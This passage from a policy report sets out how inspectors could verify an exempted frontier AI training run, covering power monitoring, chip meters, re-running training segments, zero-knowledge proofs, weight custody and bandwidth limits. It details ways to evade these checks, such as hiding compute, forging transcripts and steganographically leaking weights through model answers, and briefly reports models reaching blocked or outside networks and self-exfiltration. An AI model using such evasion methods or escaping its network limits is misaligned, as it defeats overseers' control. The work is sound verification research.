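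Article VII of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch off their chips if the authority cannot be sure that the chips are not doing prohibited work. An exemption would therefore have to specify how much certainty is enough. Otherwise the authority could approve a run and then have to stop it because it could not rule out prohibited work with its instruments.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the experiment closest to what an exempted run needs. Kimpson recorded the permitted work, which was inference or leaving the chip idle, and had a program raise an alarm at anything different. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods with hidden training, although it had been given no examples of training. In continuous monitoring over a separate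 day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically three seconds after they began.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but only about half an hour of that was inference, so the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even at the measured rate, if each of the example run's 4,096 chips had its own probe and alarm, there would be about 11,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate. Inspectors could limit their investigations to alarms that occur on hundreds of chips at once, since a large hidden run needs many chips, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

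The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for almost all the idle time, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Including some training in the recording was more serious, because the monitor could then miss hidden training later without raising extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recording, and later test the monitor by running known training. They would also need to record on several days, because a short recording from one day led to false alarms on 29% of the same inference work on other days.

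For the example run, the recordings would have to cover pre-training, both kinds of post-training, saving checkpoints and restarting after a failure. Inspectors would then need to distinguish the declared training from the training of a second model. That is probably much harder than distinguishing training from inference, because two models with the same architecture could draw almost the same current. Kimpson's experiment used one small model with 168 million weights and did not test this.

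The rise and fall of the power draw may be more useful for checking the timetable. If the example run trains on 4 million tokens per step, it would need 3.75 million steps to get through 15 trillion tokens, or one step every 1.04 seconds for 45 days. A power meter could show whether training started and stopped when the developer said it did, and roughly how long each step took. If inspectors could count the steps accurately, a second model trained between the declared steps would raise the count above the declared total. The 2026 experiments did not test such a count, and it would not reveal extra work inside a step.

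### How tightly an energy total limits the compute

If every operation used the same amount of energy, inspectors could divide the total energy by that amount to get the number of operations. Even then, the result would only be as accurate as the meter. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that Nvidia's documentation suggests an error of 5% in the chips' own power readings. For the example run, 5% is about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

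The bigger problem is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, and the chip's clock speed and voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the values. Inspectors who see only total energy use have to allow for an honest run using the higher amount. If the declared work used the lower amount, the difference could power hidden work.

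Their formula has two limits, and the lower one applies. Both are fractions of the work the chips could do at full speed in the declared format:

Energy limit = (utilization × range of energy per declared operation + uncertain overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Capacity limit = unused fraction of the chips' time × relative speed of the hidden work

The overhead is power that the chip uses for purposes other than arithmetic. On the A100, it was uncertain by 41 watts, or 0.13 picojoules for each operation the chip could do at full speed. The cheapest hidden operations used an 8-bit format, cost 0.51 picojoules each and ran at up to twice the 16-bit speed. For a run at 40% utilization, this gives:

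Energy limit = (0.40 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 = 1.11

Capacity limit = 0.60 × 2 = 1.20

If the example cluster's H100s behaved like the A100, a check of total energy use could miss up to 1.8 × 10^25 hidden operations, almost three times the size of the declared run. That is 1.11 times what the cluster could do in 45 days at full speed in a 16-bit format, which is possible because the hidden work uses a faster format.

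This is a worst case that a real schedule may be unable to reach, because the operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which is useless for training. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of real workloads that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's full capacity when declared work used about 22%. For a cluster the size of the one in the example, that would be about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, as many as in the entire declared run.

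They consider hidden training more likely to use a 16-bit format. In that case the energy limit for the example run is 0.75 and the capacity limit is 0.60, so the lower figure is all of the chips' unused capacity. Inspectors would learn nothing from the power meter that they could not work out from the number of chips and the declared utilization. The true limit for H100s could be higher, because they also support FP8, which the A100 lacks and which developers use for training.

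Further checks can reduce the uncertainty. The table applies the A100 figures to the example run at 40% utilization.

| What inspectors know | Possible hidden work, as a fraction of full capacity | Operations in 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.11 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total energy, and that any hidden work is 16-bit | 0.60 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Total energy, the clock speed, and the energy the declared work uses when inspectors re-run it | 0.30 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
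| The same, assuming that hidden operations use as much energy as those in a real language model | 0.060 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| The same, with a narrower range for the overhead of a busy chip | 0.048 | 7.5 × 10^23 |

The last three rows are not achievable yet, because inspectors cannot reliably read the clock speed without trusting the developer. If they re-ran the work without knowing the clock speed, the worst-case limit would still be about one full machine. An antenna near the rack might eventually pick up the clock signal, but Kimpson and colleagues leave that to future research. The last two rows also rest on measurements of only two configurations of a language-model layer. The calculation scales up from one chip, but a developer with thousands of chips could choose how to distribute the hidden work among them.

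Even the smallest figure, 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is more than seven times the post-training limit. An energy total could therefore show that a declaration is badly wrong, but it could not confirm the declared compute to within 10^23 FLOP, the tolerance a declaration ought to meet.

To avoid converting energy into operations, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use power meters only to measure how many hours the chips were active, then assume that the developer achieved a high but realistic utilization. If inspectors assumed 50% for the example run, the developer would have to account for 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an honest developer that reached only 40% could not do so. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors help developers reach the assumed level and perhaps compensate them. This would make honest declarations easier to check, although one country's engineers might end up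 improving a rival's training software.

### Meters built into the chips

A meter inside each chip could count operations directly instead of inferring them from energy use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could receive the meter's readings through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. The chip creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that inspectors receive before the run. During the run, the meter records clock cycles or another measure of activity, and the chip signs the reading with its private key. Inspectors can then use the public key to confirm which chip signed the reading and that nobody has changed it since.

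A valid signature does not prove that the reading was correct, because someone who had tampered with the meter could get a genuine signature on a false number. Inspectors would also need to compare the reading with the declared total that includes repeated work.

Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security circuits across the chip could each enforce a limited allowance of computing. Even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no single barrier would protect them all.
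- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but a single successful attack could defeat it.
- Developers could adapt the counters that H100s already have for operations and data traffic. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because engineers built those counters for debugging and software can reach them.

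The usual estimate of how long this would take comes from Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites. They expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years for development, and the chips to take another four years to become widespread. If development began in December 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Exempted runs might not have to wait that long, because the example run needs only 4,096 suitable chips. The authority could require such chips for an exemption as soon as a manufacturer could supply them.

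It is less clear when the meters would be secure against a state. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical tampering by states as an open research problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable attacker. A software update cannot remove a hidden flaw from a chip that is already in use.

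Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident instead of tamper-proof, so that interference leaves visible signs even if it succeeds. This standard seems reasonable for an exempted site, where inspectors can examine the chips regularly and the authority can treat tampering itself as a violation. It would not help against a flaw the manufacturer built in.

Such meters have made little visible progress since Ansari's review. In a November 2026 version of their paper, Kimpson and colleagues still say that tamper-resistant counters and attested monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". The experiments with electrical current probes are further along, because a probe can be attached to chips already in use.

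### Missile-test data under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve a similar problem when they agreed to limit long-range missiles. A test missile radios telemetry, which is sensor measurements such as acceleration, back to its engineers. Each side had long intercepted the other's telemetry to estimate what a missile could carry, but it could learn much less if the testing side encrypted the telemetry.

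START I required the testing side to broadcast all telemetry from its flight tests and, with limited exceptions, banned encryption and jamming. After a flight, the other side could compare the recordings it was given with what its own antennas had picked up, so it did not have to rely entirely on either source.

An exempted developer could give inspectors its chip readings and job logs, while inspectors made their own recordings of current and power. To falsify the chip readings, the developer would have to invent figures that matched the inspectors' recordings second by second. This would make the chip readings more trustworthy without requiring new chips. However, an external power meter cannot confirm readings of memory use or clock speed.

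START I also let the side testing a missile choose what to measure. That was less risky for missiles, because engineers needed good measurements to learn whether a missile worked, and they broadcast the same data they used. A data centre, however, could produce accurate readings for its engineers and false ones for inspectors. An exemption should therefore specify which counters the developer must record and how often.

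For the example run, reading nine counters on every chip once a second would produce about 140 billion readings in 45 days, which would fit on an ordinary disk. Probes that measure electric current produce much more data. At the 200,000 readings a second that Kimpson used, each probe would produce about 1.6 terabytes over the run. Inspectors could limit the data by recording only 300 randomly chosen chips. If 41 of the 4,096 chips, or 1%, were working on something else for the whole run, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer must not know which chips are in the sample, so every chip would need an identical probe housing, and most of the housings would be empty.

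The recordings should stay on site. Researchers have used similar physical measurements to reconstruct a model's architecture and even its weights, so a rival's inspectors could learn trade secrets from the data they need for their checks.

A mismatch between the recordings and the declaration might come from hidden work, but a failed sensor, a cooling fault or an undeclared software update could also cause one. The developer should have to explain any mismatch within a day and keep the checkpoints from before and after it, so that inspectors can re-run that part of the training if the explanation is unconvincing.

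## Checking a declaration by re-running parts of the training

Power and chip readings can show that a cluster was training something, but not that it trained the declared model on the declared data. To check that, inspectors can take a checkpoint from the run, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matches the developer's next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) builds a plan for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs around this idea, and later proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues, draw on it.

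In Shavit's plan, the developer keeps a transcript of the run. It contains the code and settings, the data in the order in which the chips used it, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. The same code, data and starting weights should lead to almost the same final weights, so a false entry should produce a mismatch. For an exempted run, the check could work like this:

1. Before the run, the developer lodges hashes of the code and of the data in its planned order.
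2. During the run, it saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment and lodges the hash immediately.
3. Once it has the hashes, the authority picks some segments at random.
4. The developer loads the code, data and starting checkpoint for those segments onto machines that both sides trust. The machines confirm that the files match the hashes.
5. The machines repeat the training and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.
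6. The authority learns only whether each segment passed.

The developer has to submit the data hashes first so that it cannot choose data to fit its final weights. Shavit would also require the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short declared seed. Otherwise, a developer could begin the declared run with a model it had already trained in secret.

### How many segments to re-run

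If a share *f* of the segments is false and the authority re-runs *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose the developer of the example run divides it into 1,000 segments. Each has 3,750 training steps, lasts 65 minutes and uses 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If 5% of the segments are false and the authority re-runs 60, it has a 95% chance of catching the fraud and uses 6% of the original compute. About 250 H100s could finish the re-runs in the time the cluster's 4,096 take to do the full run. The re-runs would total 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well above the MIRI draft's post-training limit, so the exemption would have to cover the check as well as the run.

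However, 5% of the example run is 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and smaller frauds also matter. The table shows how many segments the authority would have to re-run for a 95% chance of catching them.

| False share of the run | FLOP in false segments | Segments to re-run | Cost with 1,000 segments | Cost with 10,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^23 | 59 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 1.6% | 10^23 | 186 | 19% | 1.9% |
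| 0.16% | 10^22 | about 1,900 | Most of the run | 19% |

The chance of detection depends on how many segments the authority re-runs, not on how long they are, so shorter segments reduce the compute needed for the check. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

Shorter segments require more storage. A checkpoint from which training can resume exactly is larger than the 140-gigabyte finished model, because it must also include the running averages that the training software uses to determine how far to move each weight. With three 32-bit numbers per weight, each checkpoint would take up 840 gigabytes, and 10,000 of them would fill about 420 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. That much storage seems reasonable for catching a fraud of 10^23 FLOP using 2% of the run's compute.

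### Why identical training gives different results

Computers round numbers after most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

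Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why different types of chip add numbers in different orders. The chips have different numbers of processing units, so they divide up the work differently, and variable delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order. Each change in order alters the result only slightly, but over many steps the results of two copies of a run diverge, even if both were carried out honestly. Existing software settings can make one type of chip give repeatable results, but they do not make two types give the same results.

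To get the same results on different chips, Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate in a more precise format than the model needed and then round the results back. This removed most differences between chips. When a result was so close to the midpoint between two values that another chip might round it the other way, the trainer recorded which way it had rounded, and the auditor did the same. The method gave exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

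The example model is about 600 times larger than that version of GPT-2. Training it with the extra precision would also be much slower, since an H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed.

Newer work mostly fixes the order of the calculations instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, cites Verde, a 2025 system that gets identical results from language models on several Nvidia chips by controlling the order and using 32-bit arithmetic. That test covered running models, not training them. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that using software with repeatable results slows training by about 5%, and DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still lists the best way to check training by re-running it as an open question.

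The simplest way to check the example run would be to re-run it on H100s with software that gives repeatable results. Even then, 250 chips would have to work through the shares of 4,096 chips one after another and add up the results in the original order. The developer would need to plan for this before the run, because it could not recover the order afterwards.

Exact repetition also makes disputes easier to settle. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and the auditor each save hashes of the weights as they go. They then compare the hashes at the halfway point, at the middle of the half where they diverged, and so on. In a segment of 3,750 steps, 12 comparisons would be enough to find the first step on which they disagree. A neutral judge could then re-run that one step.

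A mismatch does not prove cheating. Cankaya notes that it could also come from a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory or from a fault in the checking software. With 4,096 chips running for 45 days, some such errors are likely, so the authority should have the segment re-run a second time before it accuses anyone.

### Forged transcripts

The practice of re-running segments comes from proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. Someone who had trained the model could produce checkpoints saved during training, whereas a thief would have only the finished weights. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, re-runs some segments and accepts any result close enough to the recorded one.

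Other researchers later produced false records that passed this test. Part of the problem is that the allowance for differences between chips also gives a forger room for error. Exact repetition would remove the need for that allowance, but it would not prevent every kind of forgery.

An exempted developer would also be in a better position to cheat than a thief. Shavit points out that the developer has the true transcript to start from when making a false one, and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Measuring the cluster's total activity would help by limiting how much compute a forger could use unnoticed.

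Proof-of-training-data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closer to what the authority needs. It is meant to show that a model came from the declared data and code. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. The declared training must actually produce the declared weights, which re-running can test. It must also be infeasible to produce such a transcript without having done that training, and this requires other tests:

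- **Random order.** The developer shuffles the data with a seed that it did not choose, so it cannot arrange the data to steer the weights towards a result it wants.
- **Recent memory.** A model usually predicts text better just after training on it. If a checkpoint does no better on the batches it has supposedly just seen, the developer may have used different ones.
- **Smooth progress.** The weights should not suddenly jump between checkpoints, and the model should improve at about the rate that its size and data would predict.

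The last two tests are particularly useful for detecting a transcript that joins parts of two different runs. Every segment may be genuine except the one at the join, so re-running 60 segments out of 1,000 would have only a 6% chance of catching that one. These tests need so little computation that they can be applied to all the segments.

Choi and colleagues' experiments supported both random ordering and the memory test. But Baker and colleagues consider the experimental evidence limited and warn that someone could invent a new attack. Srivastava and colleagues add that the memory test assumes a model briefly overfits its latest data, which may not always happen.

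A developer could also cheat by writing a "training" program that ignores the training data and copies in weights the developer calculated earlier and hid in the data files. The re-run would then match the declaration perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to have separate parts for measuring the error, calculating the adjustments and applying them. Inspectors could replace the second part with a standard version and see whether the result changed.

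Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates its own training data as it learns. The developer cannot lodge hashes of that data in advance, and there is no fixed dataset to shuffle. If post-training takes up the last three days of the example run, the authority could re-run all of it, including the model's attempts at each task. That would take about 7% of the run's compute, which seems worthwhile for the stage that could add the most dangerous abilities.

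### Machines that both sides trust

The machines that re-run parts of the training need the developer's code, data and weights. The developer has to be sure that the machines will not leak these files, and the authority has to be sure that they will not report a false pass. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

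Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. This could be done inside the developer's own data centre, which would also comply with the MIRI draft's ban on taking data away. But both governments may be unwilling to trust a chip that the other could have altered.

In Cankaya's design, each side brings its own machine, so the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Both machines receive the same files, and a result leaves the room only if both machines produce it. The developer also controls the outgoing link, so the authority's machine cannot add a hidden message. A machine rigged to cause mismatches could still leak one bit of information with each one, so the two sides would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

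If China insisted on using Chinese chips to check an American run on H100s, small rounding differences between the chips could make an honestly declared segment fail the check. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip, but China would then have to accept H100s to check this run.

Some chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, that is meant to run agreed code without exposing the data. This mode might eventually replace the separate machines, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are usually unsuitable for training the largest models.

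### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for trusted machines. The developer's own computers would produce a short file showing that a calculation followed stated rules, and the authority could check the file in seconds without seeing the weights or data. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, so a developer would still have to reveal its methods.

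The main obstacle is the work needed to produce the proof. Baker and colleagues give an overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation, but this was a rough estimate for running a model, not training one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected more recent figures, including these:

| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
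| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model | 13 minutes | One A100 |
| One LoRA training step, 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes | One A100 |
| One LoRA training step, model size not given | 17 to 31 seconds | Two to four 80-gigabyte chips |

An A100 at 40% utilization would take about 0.4 seconds to run the pass in the first row, so proving the pass takes roughly 2,000 times as long as running it. The 500,000 figure therefore looks far too high for the best systems of 2026, at least for this task. For the second row, Xia and colleagues report an overhead of about 1,000 times.

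Proving a whole run would still take far too much computation. At 1,000 times the original work, the example cluster would need about 123 years to prove its 45 days of training. LoRA is also an easy case because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the source of the third row, estimates that this makes the proof about ten times smaller than one for training all the weights.

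Proofs of full training exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes.

The authority could ask for proofs of a random sample of steps instead. If proving an ordinary training step took 10,000 times as long as running it (a rough guess), the whole example cluster would need about a week to prove 60 steps. It could re-run the same steps in about a minute. Current proof systems also use a simplified, whole-number version of the model, so the result would not exactly match a floating-point run.

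Zero-knowledge proofs may be useful sooner for interim tests. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove a checkpoint's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token test, their prototype proved the main operations in 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The authority could confirm a score this way without access to the weights, but it would learn nothing about how the developer trained the model.

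### Work missing from the transcript

A developer could submit an accurate transcript, pass every re-run, and still have trained a second, undeclared model. To find undeclared work, the authority needs inspections and measurements of power and chip activity.

A re-run can make those measurements more useful by showing how long the declared work should take. If a segment that took 65 minutes in the original run takes only 58 when re-run on the same hardware, the developer has to explain the other seven minutes. A developer could try to hide the difference by adding useless calculations to the declared code and skipping them in the real run. Inspectors could search the code for calculations that don't affect the result, but Baker and colleagues expect this padding to be especially hard to counter.

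Shavit's original plan also included a way to detect undeclared training. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the weights in the chip's memory and record a hash of them. The developer would then have to produce a transcript that accounted for each copy. Shavit's examples assume one copy per chip every ten days. At that rate, if 41 of the example run's chips trained a secret model for the full 45 days, they would make about 180 copies that matched nothing in the declaration. As with the power recordings, a random sample of 300 chips would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these copies. But this works only if the developer cannot disable or alter the software, and no chip can yet guarantee that against a state.

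## The final report and custody of the model weights

When the example run stops, the developer has one day to report the FLOP total and the location of the weights. It has until day 135 to file a full closing report, which leaves time for the long final tests that did not fit into the interim schedule. It should also file a custody declaration stating where every copy of the weights is and who can use it, and must keep that declaration accurate for as long as any copy exists. Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the authority ask for the finished model, but does not limit what the developer may do with the weights afterwards.

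### The closing report

Suppose the example run ended on day 45 as planned but used 10% more compute than the developer declared. The closing report might contain these invented entries.

| Item | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.30 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.93 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilization | 40% | 44% |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Changes to the method | Up to five cuts in the learning rate | Two cuts, on days 8 and 30 |
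| Virology laboratory questions | Halt at 50% | 47%, give or take 4 points |
| Incidents | None | Storage failure on day 19; on day 27 the model tried to reach a blocked network address |
| Checkpoints | 1,000, with hashes | 1,077 saved, 44 lost on day 19, 1,033 stored; all hashes attached |

The authority would already know about the overrun from the daily FLOP totals, so the closing report mainly has to explain it. The developer accounts for the extra 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP as follows:

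- 2.8 × 10^23 to repeat nearly two days of training after the storage failure
- 2.1 × 10^23 to train on another 0.5 trillion tokens of medical text
- 7 × 10^22 to generate reinforcement learning attempts that it then discarded, which its estimate had left out
- 7 × 10^22 that it cannot yet explain

If the training software gives repeatable results, the repeated segments should end in exactly the same weights as the lost ones, so inspectors can check them against the hashes the developer had already lodged. Inspectors should also examine the failed drives, because a "lost" checkpoint could be an undeclared copy. The discarded attempts should appear in the logs as about 500 billion generated tokens.

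In this example, the authority approved the repeated work and the extra text during the run. It did not approve the other 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the tolerance of 10^23. The developer has therefore broken the terms of its exemption, even if the unexplained computation was harmless. That computation would take the whole cluster about 11 hours and is seven times the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report. Inspectors should compare the job logs with the power recordings to find out when it ran.

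The virology score is below the stop trigger, but its margin of error extends to 51%, so the authority should repeat the test with new questions before any doctor uses the model.

### The custody declaration

On day 135, the custody declaration for the same run might look like this.

| Copy | Place and use | Access or witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Two servers in the declared hall, answering doctors' questions | 12,000 doctors, by text only; six operators, who must work in pairs |
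| Finished model | Test server with no outside connection | The authority's testers and four of the developer's staff |
| Finished model and 1,033 checkpoints | Encrypted, in a sealed cabinet | Any two of three key holders: the authority, the developer's state and a rival state |
| Trial model made from the day-27 checkpoint | Deleted on day 31 | One American and one Chinese inspector |
| Judge model made from the day-42 checkpoint | Deleted on day 60 | The same inspectors |

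The access list has to include contractors and anyone else with a working account. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, according to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. People with this kind of access can misuse a model without stealing its weights.

The declaration also has to list every model derived from the run, including fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions. Hashes do little to help inspectors find undeclared ones, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. If inspectors found a suspicious model elsewhere, they would have to compare its weights or answers with those of the sealed copy.

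For deleted models, the authority could adapt the MIRI draft's rule for broken chips, which requires oversight and a destruction certificate. Inspectors could watch technicians shred the drives that held the model. The certificate would prove that the drives were destroyed, but not that nobody had copied the model first.

A theft of the weights would make the custody declaration false, so the developer should correct the declaration when it reports the theft. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy recommendations, already treats unauthorised removal or malicious modification of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

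### Why nuclear bookkeeping does not work for copies

Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft from a plant's books and a measurement of what is left:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 102, then 8 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats that amount as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurements are never perfect, so a large plant will usually show some apparent gain or loss, but a big enough theft leaves a shortfall.

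Counting the copies of the weights will not reveal a theft by copying, because the original file stays in place. Suppose a developer has three copies, makes two more and deletes one. Inspectors should find four, and they will still find four if an engineer has secretly made another copy and taken it home.

The formula does work for objects that nobody can copy, such as drives. The developer could register the serial number of every drive that has ever held the weights, and inspectors could count the drives in the hall and match the rest to destruction certificates. A missing drive would be grounds for suspicion, just as missing plutonium is. Someone could still read the weights from a registered drive and send them out over a cable, so custody also depends on limiting outgoing data, logging access and securing the hardware.

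### Limiting outgoing data

The example model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. Copying them out of the building over an ordinary office line of 1 gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes. To make the transfer take a year, the developer would have to limit the line to about 35 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

Such a slow line would still be enough for the 12,000 doctors. At about four bytes per token, it could carry 95 million tokens a day, or 190,000 answers of 500 tokens, which is almost 16 answers a day for each doctor. Most doctors would ask during working hours, so a daily allowance of about 380 megabytes would be more practical than a constant speed limit. Questions and patient records could come in at full speed, because the limit applies only to outgoing data.

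Other uses would be much more restricted. A one-megabyte scan marked up by the model would take nearly four minutes to send back, and an engineer in another city would wait 26 days for a 10-gigabyte log. Engineers would have to work in the building, and the model could not produce video or speech for more than a handful of users.

A year is also optimistic, because a thief could first convert the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each, usually with a modest loss of quality. This would shrink the file to 35 gigabytes, which the thief could send out in three months. Extending that to a year would mean limiting the line to about 48,000 answers a day. The limit also has to apply to all copies combined. If ten hospitals each had the full model and their own 35-kilobit line, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in about five weeks.

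Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025 and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It hopes eventually to set the limits low enough that it would very probably detect a theft before the thief had copied the whole file, even if the thief controlled much of its network. Such limits can also slow down a model that is copying its own weights to outside computers. OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached outside computers during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

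### Weights hidden in a model's answers

A thief could send the weights out over the permitted line by hiding them in the model's answers. When a language model writes, it gives each possible next token a probability, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a short seed. Someone who controls the server can instead choose between two plausible tokens to send a hidden 0 or 1. An accomplice posing as a doctor can then reassemble the weights from thousands of normal-looking answers.

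*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a random sample of answers on a separate, trusted server. The server uses the same weights, question and seed to work out which token the software should have picked at each point. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computation than writing one. Because of rounding differences between computers, a few tokens will not match even when nobody has tampered with the answer, and a careful thief can hide data only among these mismatches.

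For a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the data that a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, the example model's 95 million tokens a day would produce up to 950,000 daily false alarms at the 1% rate and 9,500 at the 0.01% rate.

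A later method avoids this problem by combining evidence from many answers. In Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, the monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer has more suspicious mismatches than honest traffic would produce, and otherwise by 1 or slightly less. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the questions and software stay similar to those used to set it up.

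In tests on four models, the monitor caught every thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. In the same comparison, the 2025 rule from Rinberg and colleagues missed all of these thieves and raised alarms on all the honest traffic. But Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine alarms, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the rule to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token.

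Thieves who knew the seed could avoid detection by leaking slowly. On one model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token throughout the 250-answer test. At that rate, sending the example model's weights would take about 37 trillion tokens, or more than 1,000 years on the 35-kilobit line, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 17 answers. The server that doctors use should therefore never hold the keys to the sealed cabinet.

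Both methods also assume that the thief does not control the checking server or the logs. That is reasonable when a company is guarding against a hacker, but the authority must also consider that the company may be smuggling out its own model. Inspectors would therefore have to control the checking server and the only outgoing cable. As with the power recordings, they would also need to supervise the collection of honest answers used to set up the monitor.

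If the 0.5% figure held for the example model, the developer could in theory raise the limit 200-fold, to 7 megabits per second, and a hidden leak of the weights would still take a year. Raising it that far would be a mistake because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this with American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The agencies accused six companies of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

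A distiller trains a student model on the original model's genuine answers, so a check for hidden messages won't detect it. Collecting two trillion tokens, enough to train a student with 7 billion weights from scratch, would take nearly 60 years at 35 kilobits per second but about three and a half months at 7 megabits per second. Even at the slower rate, a distiller could collect 300 million tokens, a useful amount for fine-tuning, in about three days. The developer therefore also needs per-user limits and a log of who received which answers. It can declare the students it trains itself but may never learn about those trained by others.

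### Current security commitments

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels that companies still use as a reference. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and Level 3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and Level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly Level 3. The weights from an exempted run would be an obvious target for rival states, so they would need at least Level 4 security.

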